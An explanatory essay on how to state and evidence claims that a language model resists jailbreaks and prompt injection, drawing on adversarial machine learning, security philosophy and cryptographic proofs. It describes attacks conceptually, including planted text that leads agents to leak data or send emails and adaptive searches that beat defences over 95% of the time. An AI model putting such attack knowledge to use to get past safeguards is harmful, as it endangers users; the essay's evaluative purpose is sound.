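# What a justified claim that an AI system resists attack should look like

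## What does it mean to say that a system resists attack?

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. The companies that release these models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a nerve agent. Many developers also add filters that screen what users type and what the model writes, or monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. Measures meant to stop misuse, including refusal training, are called safeguards. People try to get past them out of curiosity, for research, or to get help causing harm. A developer who states that a system will withstand these attempts is making a robustness claim. Regulators and customers have to decide how far to rely on that claim, but the usual short version, "this model is robust to jailbreaks", gives them almost nothing to check.

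A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes it as a direct attack because the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. An attacker plants text in a web page, an email or a file, and the model acts against the user's wishes after reading it during a task. Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly and call attacks through planted text "indirect prompt injection". Jailbreaks mostly produce harmful content, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second*, while injections can leak a person's private data, delete files or send emails that the person never authorised.

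Both are related to an older kind of attack, the adversarial example, which is an input, often a photograph, that someone alters slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers have used this method to make image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Much of what researchers know about testing defences comes from a decade of work on such images.

### Six blanks to fill in

Any test of a defence has to start from a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. The sentence about jailbreaks has both faults. If a researcher worked for three weeks with a copy of the model's internal parameters and extracted a recipe for a poison, the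 developer could answer that the claim only covered people using the website. Yet on a strict reading, a teenager getting the model to swear would be enough to make the claim false.

Nobody can settle either dispute until the developer specifies six things: the exact system and version, what counts as a successful attack, the attacker's access, the attack budget (the time, money, computation, queries and skill the attacker may spend), the evidence, and the date. An attack must also keep to these terms to refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence meant to withstand changes to an image up to a stated size, using a particular measure of distance. An attack whose changes are small only by some other measure is useful research, but it does not break the defence, because the designers never claimed to stop it.

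### Which system, and when

It is hard to specify which system a claim covers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that developers update many influential models silently, so outsiders cannot tell which version they are testing. Outsiders also rarely test a model alone. The system may include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and the same model with a different filter is a different system.

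Whether a model resists an attack can also depend on its settings. One such setting is the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text. Meta originally recommended a system prompt for its Llama 2 models that dealt with safety. It later removed the prompt, so *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a comparison of attacks and defences, leaves it out of its experiments. "Llama 2 resists this attack" could therefore refer to the model with or without that prompt.

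The claim should include the date of the test because systems change and attackers learn. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, argues that if designers modify a defence after a test, the next test has to use knowledge of the new version. A result from March applies only to the system as it was then and to the attacks people could think of at the time.

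### What counts as a success

Resisting attack is easy to define for an image classifier, because its label is either right or wrong. Researchers can also set an exact limit on the attacker, such as changing each pixel's value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. It is harder to define for a language model, because almost any text is a permissible input and whether an output is "harmful" is a matter of judgement. Rando and colleagues note that people without expertise struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. Some successful attacks also give the attacker nothing new, as when a user pastes in a dangerous passage and asks the model to repeat it.

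Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. Measuring it requires a list of requests and a judge, often another language model, that decides which answers count. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined both. In a study by Chu and colleagues, models had complied with between 31% and 52% of 160 supposedly forbidden requests with no jailbreak at all. Those rates are less alarming than they would otherwise be because some of the requests were not clearly forbidden. One was a question about how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Of the ten requests in the category of political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly fine.

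The judge brings in errors of its own. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that testers should expect to measure is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Two systems with the same α get different scores if the judge errs differently on their answers. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is right about 80% of answers from each, yet the expected scores are 46% and 60%. One system looks clearly safer only because of the judge's errors. Rando and colleagues add the extreme case of a developer who uses the judge itself as an output filter and so gets a perfect score no matter what the filter misses.

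### What the attacker can reach and know

An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and parameters, and can compute how each small change to an input would shift the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further, by whether the service returns the model's numerical scores for each possible next word or only the finished text. Anything between white-box and black-box access, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters, is called grey-box access.

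The labels "white-box" and "black-box" still don't fully specify what an attacker can do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, covers both kinds of attacker but assumes that neither can fine-tune the model (train it further) or write the opening words of its answer. Those assumptions are reasonable for a study of prompts, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, can do both.

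Even a company that lets nobody see its model may have to assume that attackers know how its filters work. This assumption comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher. The second, as translated in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the system must not require secrecy and the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. All the security has to lie in the key, the short secret that the users choose and can change. Claude Shannon adopted the same rule in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), where the enemy "knows the system being used". He expected the objection that real enemies often do not know it, and called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since people eventually find out how a system works.

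Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. Under their version, a defender may keep secret only a small amount of information that is easy to replace after a leak and that an attacker cannot work out by querying the system. Random noise that a defence draws afresh for each input qualifies. One fixed noise pattern added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A developer can still keep a filter's design private, and this may slow attackers down, but nobody knows how long a claim that depends on that secrecy will hold.

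### Average case, worst case and the price of trying

A filter might stop 99.9% of harmful requests as ordinary users phrase them. That figure, which would be excellent for many products, measures average-case performance, or how often the system fails on inputs drawn from normal use. An attacker's inputs are not drawn from normal use. If each new phrasing had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, someone who tried 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3,000 tries would raise that to 95%. An attacker who learns from each refusal should need fewer. An attacker who finds a phrasing that works can reuse it and share it, and the filter will not stop it. A phrasing that works on most harmful requests in a domain is a universal jailbreak.

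Worst-case performance concerns whether any input available to the attacker makes the system fail. For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues express the difference between average-case and worst-case error as a formula. Average-case error is the mean of the model's error on each ordinary image. Worst-case error is the mean, over the same images, of the largest error an attacker can cause by altering each one within the permitted limit. A few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate average-case error, but estimating worst-case error requires finding a maximum, which sampling does poorly. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a test on a million of them has just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

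People disagree about how much a small failure rate matters. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes often about prompt injection, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by keeping commands and data apart. Willison (2025) argues that if this remedy were only 99% effective, nothing that relies on such databases would be safe. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he writes that catching 95% of attacks, as some products advertise, is "very much a failing grade" in web security. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which proposes measuring attacks by the computation they use, instead aims to make attacks demanding enough to deter realistic attackers. That seems a fair aim where every attacker has to do the work. It is much weaker where one skilled person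 can find a jailbreak and post it, because others can then use it without that work until the developer blocks it.

On either view, a success rate means little unless we know how much effort the attacker was allowed. *Risk Under Pressure* describes two models that both score 100% because every attack succeeds within the allowed number of queries, although one model takes ten times as much effort to break. Comparing attacks that get different numbers of attempts is just as misleading. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their new attack and 31% for an established one on the same model, but the new attack could pick the best of 392 answers to each request, while the established one had a single answer. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

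Chouldechova and colleagues then gave a Llama 2 model the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues, unaltered, fifty times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. Many of the requests were harmless, so neither figure measures danger. But the experiment shows that repeating requests can by itself produce a high success rate, so a claim has to state how many attempts the testers made.

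### What stands behind the claim

The first thing to ask about a test offered as evidence of resistance is whether its attacks took account of the defence. A static evaluation uses a fixed list of attacks chosen without regard to the system being tested, whereas an adaptive attacker knows the defence, designs the attack against it and changes course after each failure. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* requires that the attack come after the designers have fully specified the defence, and that only the threat model restrict it. The two kinds of test can give very different results. Nasr and colleagues examined two defences against prompt injection that add or rearrange text around the user's instructions. A standard list of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but their own adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

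Even a careful static test needs a fixed procedure. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the industry consortium MLCommons acknowledges that choices unrelated to the attacks could change the results of its earlier work, and sets out an end-to-end method to give later scores a stable baseline for comparison.

Four kinds of evidence can support a robustness claim. The first is a proof, which derives resistance from stated assumptions and covers every attacker they allow, including those nobody has thought of. Vassilev and colleagues report that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, which would hold however much computing power an attacker had, and that many defences were adopted because they appear to work. The second kind is survival of long public attack. Specialists may have tried for decades to break a published cipher and failed,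 though it is hard to know how much to infer from their failure. The third kind, used by engineers of secure systems, is an estimate of the time, skill and equipment a capable team needs to get in. The fourth kind, and the usual one for language models, is statistical testing, in which testers run a sample of attacks and report the share that succeed. The result applies to real attackers only as far as their attacks resemble the sample.

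## Can failed attacks show that a system is secure?

Much of the evidence for robustness claims comes from failed attacks. A developer hires a red team, a group that tries to break the system as an attacker would, and after a month the team reports that it found no way in. The team would report the same thing whether the system was secure or its members were unlucky or unskilled.

### What nobody can observe

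*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues more generally that one successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because security means avoiding harm in the future as well as in the past. So anyone who predicts a break without giving a deadline can never be proved wrong. For example, Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but a person who thinks such passwords are unsafe can always answer that no attacker has turned up yet.

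No observation can refute a claim that a security measure is necessary. For example, refuting the claim that no chatbot is secure without an output filter would take a secure chatbot that has no filter, and nobody can establish that any chatbot is secure. A single successful attack on a chatbot with a filter, however, would refute the claim that a filter is sufficient. Herley concludes that security advice can only accumulate, because new attacks can give reasons to add measures and no possible observation can show that a measure is unnecessary.

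Passwords show where this leads. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a thief who steals one from getting into the others. If we treat it as necessary, a person with 100 accounts and a random 40-bit password for each has to memorise 4,525 random bits, which Herley compares to learning 1,362 digits of pi. (The passwords themselves account for 4,000 of those bits, and remembering which belongs to which account takes the other 525.)

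The weaker claim that a measure "improves security" is not much easier to test. If people who use the measure suffer as much fraud as people who don't, its supporters can explain the result in several ways, some of them reasonable. The measure may protect against an event that hasn't happened yet, as lifeboats do. Attackers may have found an easier route for now. And if an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to detect any difference.

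A robustness claim is the claim that particular safeguards are sufficient for a system to withstand a particular attacker. A jailbreak within the claim's terms would refute it, so the claim is falsifiable under Herley's argument. But by the same argument, no number of failed attacks can establish it for good. People also make claims of necessity about AI, such as that no model is safe to release without a particular safeguard, and those are unfalsifiable under Herley's argument.

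Herley's partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. The conditions have to be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because if no attack comes, one can always say that the attackers lacked motivation. By contrast, anyone who can hire five skilled people can test the claim that they will not find a universal jailbreak in 500 hours of work using only the public website.

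The security writer Bruce Schneier mostly agreed with the argument. His post *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) accepts that even for ciphers, the most anyone can say is that many clever people have spent long hours trying to break them and failed. He adds that people can still estimate what different measures cost and achieve, and choose between them, even if this is often "more of an art than a science". Herley accepted this point in the comments, but complained that people too often override it by invoking a sufficiently motivated attacker. Another commenter objected that some programming languages guarantee the absence of a whole class of memory errors. Herley answered that one can certainly prove that a program has such a property, but that no observation can refute the claim that a program must have it to be secure.

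### Learning from breaks

In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), Herley and Paul van Oorschot, a computer scientist at Carleton University, ask how security research could become more scientific. They want researchers to state their assumptions, separate mathematical results from observations, and try to refute beliefs instead of collecting support for them. A proof of security covers a mathematical model, and only observation can settle whether a real system matches that model. In their view, a proof is valuable because it concentrates doubt on a few assumptions.

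Their main example of an untested assumption is the rule that passwords should mix letters, digits and symbols. Robert Morris and Ken Thompson recommended it in 1978, assuming it would push people towards random-looking strings. They also recommended that computers store passwords only in scrambled form, which made it hard to check whether the rule worked. For about three decades hardly anyone tried, while organisations put great effort into making users comply. Measurements eventually showed that the rule did not have the predicted effect.

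On this view, a test counts for more if it is severe, meaning that it would probably show the belief to be false if it were false. Herley and van Oorschot cite an experiment on the common rule that employees must change their passwords regularly. The experimenters tried to guess people's new passwords from their old ones, and often could. The rule might easily have passed a less severe test, such as a count of how many employees complied.

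Marcel Böhme of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy argues in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) that security claims improve through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do and Imre Lakatos thought even mathematical theorems do. One of the paper's examples is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers wrote 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, and proved that it kept programs' secrets apart under a stated policy. Four years later, the Spectre attack exploited processors that carry out instructions before establishing whether the program needs them. Small differences in timing let the attacker infer secret data. The designers had not required running times to be independent of secrets because nobody had known this was necessary. After such a break, Böhme advises working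 out why the defence missed the attack, repairing it against the most general version of that attack, and then looking for the next one.

*How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* (Böhme, 2025) measures security by the resources an attacker needs instead of treating it as a yes-or-no property. Phone makers have never stopped people from breaking their phones' restrictions, but a foothold that was enough to do so a few years ago is now only the start of a year's work. A lack of reported flaws is weak evidence of security when nobody has a reason to attack, so a product with many published flaws may be more secure than one with none. Böhme also doubts that raising a defence's score from 99% to 100% on a benchmark of known attacks shows much.

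Companies can give people a reason to attack their systems by paying for reports of flaws. If nobody claims the reward, Böhme infers that the system is at least as secure as the sum on offer. That inference seems too generous. Suppose a system can be broken with $30,000 of work, but skilled people believe there is only a one-in-ten chance that a break exists. A $100,000 reward is then worth $10,000 to them on average, so they don't try, and the reward goes unclaimed. An unclaimed reward is much better evidence if the company knows that capable people spent time trying to win it.

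Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, object to using refutation as the standard. They argue that Herley and van Oorschot rely on a philosophy of science that later scholars have largely modified or rejected. A refutation is final only when the statement being tested has a precise logical form, and useful statements in biology or sociology seldom do. Spring and colleagues would rather ask when a set of observations warrants a conclusion. Claims about language models partly support their objection, since people can disagree about whether an answer was harmful enough to count as a successful attack. Spring and colleagues still endorse much of Herley and van Oorschot's practical advice, including the call to make claims explicit. Their question also suits failed attacks better than Herley's does, because a failed attack can support a claim without proving it, and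 we can use probability theory to calculate how much support it gives.

### How much a failed attack should count

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious flaw, meaning one that an attacker within the threat model could exploit. A red team that would find such a flaw 80% of the time finds nothing. Out of 100 such systems, 50 would have a flaw, and the team would find it in 40 of them and miss it in 10. The team would also find nothing in the 50 systems without a flaw, so 10 of the 60 systems in which it found nothing would have one. The regulator's probability should therefore fall from 0.5 to 10/60, or about 0.17.

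A weaker team that finds such flaws only 10% of the time would miss 45 of the 50. It would come back with nothing from 95 systems, 45 of them flawed, and the probability would fall only to about 0.47. The two teams may have worked the same number of hours and written the same report. In general, if p is the probability of a flaw before the test and d is the chance that the team would find a flaw if there were one, Bayes' theorem gives

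P(flaw, given that the team found nothing) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)],

provided the team never reports a flaw that isn't there.

A second strong team helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. It would find 8 of the 10 flaws that the first team missed, leaving 2 flawed systems among 52, so the probability that a remaining system is flawed would be about 0.04. Independence is a demanding condition, because the second team must still have an 80% chance of finding each flaw that the first team missed. If it has read the same papers and runs the same software, it will tend to miss the same 10 flaws, and the probability will stay near 0.17. Even if it has a 10% chance of finding each of them, the probability drops only to 0.15.

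Hiring more weak testers is unlikely to make up for their weakness. About fifteen independent teams of the 10% kind would have to fail to provide as much evidence as one failure by the strong team, and fifteen weak teams are unlikely to be independent. Repeated static evaluations aren't independent either, because every developer who runs the same list of attacks repeats the same test. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, a standard list could fail almost every time against a defence that an adaptive search broke, so its failures were almost no evidence that the defence would hold.

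Two of the numbers in this calculation are hard to estimate. One is d, the team's chance of finding a flaw. A developer could estimate it by giving the team systems with known weaknesses and counting how many it finds, although known weaknesses may be easier to find than the rest. If everyone rates a team's chance at 80% but it is actually 50%, the team's failure leaves the probability of a flaw at 0.33, about double what the regulator believes.

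The other is the starting probability. Someone who has watched a long series of defences fall might initially put the probability that the system can be broken at 0.95 instead of 0.5. If one strong team fails to break it, the figure falls to 0.79, and if two independent strong teams fail, it falls to 0.43. After all that expensive work, this person thinks the system only slightly more likely to be secure than not, though that is still a large change of mind. Someone who starts at 1 will stay there however many attacks fail.

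### If some attack always exists

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails (filters, rules and other safeguards around a model) is robust against every adversarial prompt. If the proof is correct, the probability that some jailbreak exists should start at 1 for every system of this kind, regardless of what red teams find.

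*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) contains the proof. It adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev models the guardrails as a checker that receives a statement and a supposed proof of it, and accepts the statement only if the proof is valid. In this model, prompts can have any length and the computer has unlimited time. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by starting it with a harmless remark about the weather.

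For large enough n, the checker cannot verify the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits" for any forbidden prompt x. Yet the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. Then someone could write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and outputs the prompt in question. Apart from a fixed part, this program only has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large enough n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits, but it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction.

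The proof shows that no checker can prove certain facts about how far a prompt can be compressed, but a filter doesn't need those facts to block the prompt. Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy prohibits and blocks, so the guardrails have already stopped every prompt in the proof. The paper then concludes, without argument, that some prompts will evade any policy. That conclusion needs a further assumption, because the proof doesn't require the system to be useful, and a filter that refuses every prompt would be useless but would let nothing through.

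Real systems limit the length of a prompt, and Vassilev offers a second theorem for them, with much the same proof. But a length limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, and a filter could consult it. The list can't be built in practice because, as Vassilev says, there are not enough resources on Earth to go through all the strings that fit into a modern model's input.

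The conclusion is probably still true, at least for any chatbot that people would want to use. The better argument for it in Vassilev's paper is the informal one about language. A historian, a cryptography student and a thief could all ask how people break the encryption that banks use. A filter that lets the historian and the student get an answer will sometimes let the thief get one too.

Even if every useful system has some prompt that gets through, that prompt may be very hard to find. One of the possible keys will always open a message encrypted with a 128-bit key, but trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a successful prompt. In the regulator's calculation, "flaw" therefore has to mean a prompt that a given attacker would find within a given budget, not just any prompt that would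 succeed. The probability that a system has such a flaw can be well below 1, and it falls further when a strong team fails to find one.

A different impossibility result does concern how much computation attack and defence require. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and co-authors, 2025) proves that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, there are language models for which an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from innocent ones. It also describes a natural setting in which filtering a model's outputs is computationally intractable. An easy attack that is infeasible to filter is much worse for defenders than the mere existence of a jailbreak.

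Ball and colleagues prove only that such models exist, so no one can promise an external filter that would make every possible model safe. The proof doesn't show that a particular commercial model is one of them, or that a particular filter on it would be easy to get past. People still have to find that out by attacking it. NIST quotes Vassilev as saying that the goal is to make finding new exploits cost more than attackers can spend. One cheap jailbreak would refute a developer's claim to have reached that goal.

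## What does a security proof in cryptography establish?

A security proof covers every attack within defined limits on the attacker, including those that even a skilled red team might not think of, provided that some mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) divides such a result into four parts: a description of the scheme, a definition of the attacker, the assumptions, and the proof itself. The survey mostly documents how each part has gone wrong.

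### The attack as a game

Secure encryption is surprisingly hard to define. Requiring only that nobody can work out the secret key is too weak, because, as Goldreich (2006) points out in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, a "cipher" that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged meets this requirement. Requiring only that nobody can recover the whole message is also too weak, because a scheme could encrypt the second half and leave the first half readable. According to Goldreich, people proved that schemes satisfied definitions like these, and others later broke the schemes.

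The usual solution is to give the attacker generous powers and count even a small leak as a win. In the game for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (plaintext is the unencrypted message), a referee picks a random key and secretly flips a coin. The attacker writes a left message and a right message, which must be the same length because encryption doesn't normally hide length. The referee encrypts the left message if the coin landed heads and the right one if it landed tails, then returns the result. The attacker can repeat this many times, choosing each pair based on earlier results, and finally has to guess how the coin landed.

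Few real attackers get to choose the messages, but attackers who can't tell which of two messages they chose was encrypted also can't read half of an unknown one. The game also exposes less obvious weaknesses, such as a scheme always turning the same message into the same ciphertext (the encrypted text). Against such a scheme, the attacker first submits "accept" on both sides, then "accept" on the left and "refuse" on the right. If the two ciphertexts match, the coin landed heads. The attacker wins every time, so a scheme has to vary its output, for example by adding randomness, to meet the definition.

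Anyone can win half the games by guessing, so cryptographers measure how much better than that an attacker does. In lecture slides, Mihir Bellare, a cryptographer at the University of California, San Diego, defines the attacker's advantage as

P(attacker answers "right" when the referee encrypts the right-hand messages) − P(attacker answers "right" when the referee encrypts the left-hand messages).

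Pure guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. An attacker who is correct 75% of the time in both cases scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Shoup's *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001) defines advantage in a related game as the distance between the chance of a correct guess and one half, which would give the same attacker 0.25. The choice of definition makes no real difference as long as people state it. Under either definition, a scheme is secure if every attacker with a given amount of time and a given number of queries has a tiny advantage.

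### From an attacker to a solved problem

Nobody can examine every possible attacker, but a security reduction makes this unnecessary. It gives a method for using any successful attacker to solve a problem that people believe is hard.

Counter mode is a common way to encrypt long messages with a block cipher such as AES, which scrambles 128 bits at a time under a secret key. The sender picks a random starting number, runs the cipher on that number and the ones after it, and masks the message with the outputs. The security proof assumes that nobody without the key can tell the cipher's outputs from those of a function chosen at random.

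Suppose that some program A wins the guessing game against counter mode. We can then use A, without knowing how it works, to write a program B that tests the assumption. B has access to a sealed box that contains either the cipher with a secret key or a random function, and has to determine which. To do this, B runs the guessing game for A. It flips a coin to choose left or right, takes A's pairs of messages, covers the messages on that side with masks from the box, and waits for A's guess. If the box contains a random function, the masks are random and A can do no better than chance, unless the same number goes into the box twice. If the box contains the cipher, A is playing the real game and wins more often than chance. So B answers "cipher" when A guesses correctly and "random" when A doesn't.

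Bellare gives the exact result:

A's advantage ≤ 2 × B's advantage + σ²/2ⁿ,

where σ is the total number of blocks encrypted and n is the number of bits in a block. The factor of 2 is there because an attacker with advantage a guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + a/2, so B picks up only half of it. The last term allows for repeated numbers. With AES it is only 2⁻⁴⁸ after 2⁴⁰ blocks, or about 18 terabytes, but at 2⁶⁴ blocks it reaches 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

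So if AES is as hard to tell from a random function as cryptographers believe, no attacker who runs for about this long, has this many blocks encrypted and can ask only for encryptions will exceed the bound. Nobody has proved that AES is that hard to tell from a random function. Cryptographers believe it because years of attempts to break AES have failed. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who can get ciphertexts decrypted or measure a chip's power use. The reduction replaces a question about a whole encryption scheme with a question about one component. Goldreich argues for this approach on the grounds that people can judge a simple assumption much better than a complicated system.

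### Counting what the proof loses

Many theorists state reductions without numbers, showing only that an efficient attack on the scheme would give an efficient solution to the hard problem. Bellare and Rogaway (1996), in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, calculated how much security remains at an actual key size, an approach now called concrete security. A digital signature is a number that anyone can check against a message but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In the scheme they analysed, Full Domain Hash, the signer uses a hash function to turn the message into a random-looking number, then runs the RSA function backwards on it. RSA is easy to compute forwards but, as far as anyone knows, hard to reverse without the key.

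The reduction is given a number y and must reverse RSA on it. It runs a forger, whose requests for hashes and signatures it must answer without the secret key. For every message but one, it picks the signature first, runs RSA forwards on it, and returns the result as the hash. For the remaining message, chosen at random, it returns y as the hash. If the forger produces a valid signature on that message, the signature is the solution. But a forger who asks for the hashes of a billion messages will pick that one only about once in a billion tries.

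So if attackers can reverse RSA with probability at most ε′ in the time they have, the proof limits the probability of forgery only to

ε = (number of signatures + number of hashes) × ε′.

Bellare and Rogaway consider a forger who can obtain 2³⁰ signatures and compute 2⁶⁰ hashes. Even if the chance of reversing RSA is 2⁻⁶¹, their proof guarantees only that forgery succeeds at most about half the time, which is useless.

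Jean-Sébastien Coron later found a proof for the same scheme that loses only a factor equal to the number of signatures, which can still be large. Suppose the hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps to solve and an attacker can collect 2⁴⁰ signatures, about a trillion. The proof then guarantees only that forgery takes at least 2¹²⁸ / 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ steps. A million machines each performing a trillion steps per second would finish 2⁸⁸ steps in about ten years, while 2¹²⁸ steps would take them about a trillion times as long.

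The 88 bits are a lower limit. The best real attack may still take 2¹²⁸ steps, but it is risky to assume so. Koblitz and Menezes describe a signature scheme called MQDSS. Its designers had a proof without concrete numbers, and they chose a key size for 128-bit security based on the best known attacks on the underlying problem. In 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature in about 2⁹⁵ operations, without contradicting the proof. Some reductions lose so much that the guarantee means nothing in practice. One well-known reduction in lattice-based cryptography, a family of schemes meant to withstand quantum computers, loses a factor of 2⁵⁰⁴ for reasonable parameters.

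Bellare and Rogaway removed almost all of the loss in their reduction by changing the scheme to mix a fresh random value into each hash. They estimated that Full Domain Hash needs a 3,447-bit public key to get the guarantee that the new scheme gives with 1,024 bits, and longer keys make signing slower.

### How proved schemes have failed

OCB2 encrypts messages and adds a tag that reveals tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and the international standards body ISO adopted it in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed that an attacker could forge a message after seeing a single encryption of mostly known text. Inoue and Minematsu had gone back to the proof partly for educational purposes and noticed a small gap. One of OCB2's components is secure only if the scheme obeys certain restrictions, and OCB2 sometimes broke them. They trusted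 the design and tried to repair the proof, but found forgeries instead. Within three weeks other researchers had worked out how to read encrypted messages too, and ISO moved to withdraw the scheme. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying". A later version of the scheme, OCB3, seemed safe.

A scheme with a faulty security proof isn't always open to attack. OAEP, which Bellare and Rogaway introduced in 1994, prepares messages for encryption with a function such as RSA, and the RSA version became an industry standard. Cryptographers widely believed that Bellare and Rogaway had proved it secure in a harder game, where the attacker can also have any ciphertext decrypted except the target. In a proof of this kind, the reduction has to answer the decryption requests without the private key. Shoup found that the argument worked only if the reduction had certain values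 used to create the target ciphertext, but a reduction with those values would already have the answer it was supposed to extract from the attacker. The argument therefore covered only attackers who stop asking for decryptions once they have seen the target.

Shoup also proved that no reduction of the standard kind could close this gap for OAEP in general. But he used RSA's special algebraic properties to sketch a proof for one version of RSA-OAEP. Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues then proved OAEP secure under a formally stronger assumption, which was enough to cover RSA-OAEP in general. The standard had been sound all along, but Shoup described this as "essentially by accident, rather than by design".

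Sometimes the proof is correct but the attacker does something the model leaves out. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that TLS, the protocol that protects connections between browsers and websites, used a secure way of combining encryption with authentication, and wrote that implementations at the time were safe. The proof left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a whole number of blocks. In 2003 four researchers showed that a server might reveal, for instance through its response time, whether it had rejected an altered message because of bad padding or a bad authentication tag. An attacker could use that difference to recover some of the text.

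The next version of TLS reduced the difference in timing, and people thought the remainder was too small to exploit. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson and two colleagues proved the new version secure, but warned that their result might not hold if the system revealed why a decryption had failed. Two years later Paterson and Nadhem AlFardan published an attack that used the remaining timing difference. Koblitz and Menezes, who recount the episode, describe a cycle in which each attack led to a new protocol and a new model, until TLS 1.3 dropped that mode of encryption in 2018.

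A proof can also describe a slightly different system from the one people use. When two Bluetooth devices pair, they exchange points on a curve and then check whether anyone has altered them. Yehuda Lindell's 2009 proof assumed that this check covered both coordinates of each point, but the real protocol checked only the first. In 2018, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann used this gap to attack every Bluetooth implementation.

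Koblitz and Menezes list ten important results with errors in their proofs. Judging by the dates in the list, each error was published two to eleven years after the proof. Koblitz and Menezes blame rushed conference reviewing and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers aren't expected to read. Software that checks proofs should catch logical errors, but it can't check whether the model fits the real system. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack on one option in TLS 1.3 that both an automated analysis and proofs written by hand had missed.

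### The quarrel over "provable security"

These failures contributed to a bitter dispute. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), Koblitz and Menezes argued that the theorem-proof approach of pure mathematics is "often of limited relevance" to cryptography. The *Journal of Cryptology*'s *Editor's Note* (2007) classed the article as a position paper and acknowledged that some researchers thought the journal shouldn't print it. Koblitz then presented the argument to a general mathematical audience in *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography* (2007), and leading theorists responded with angry letters.

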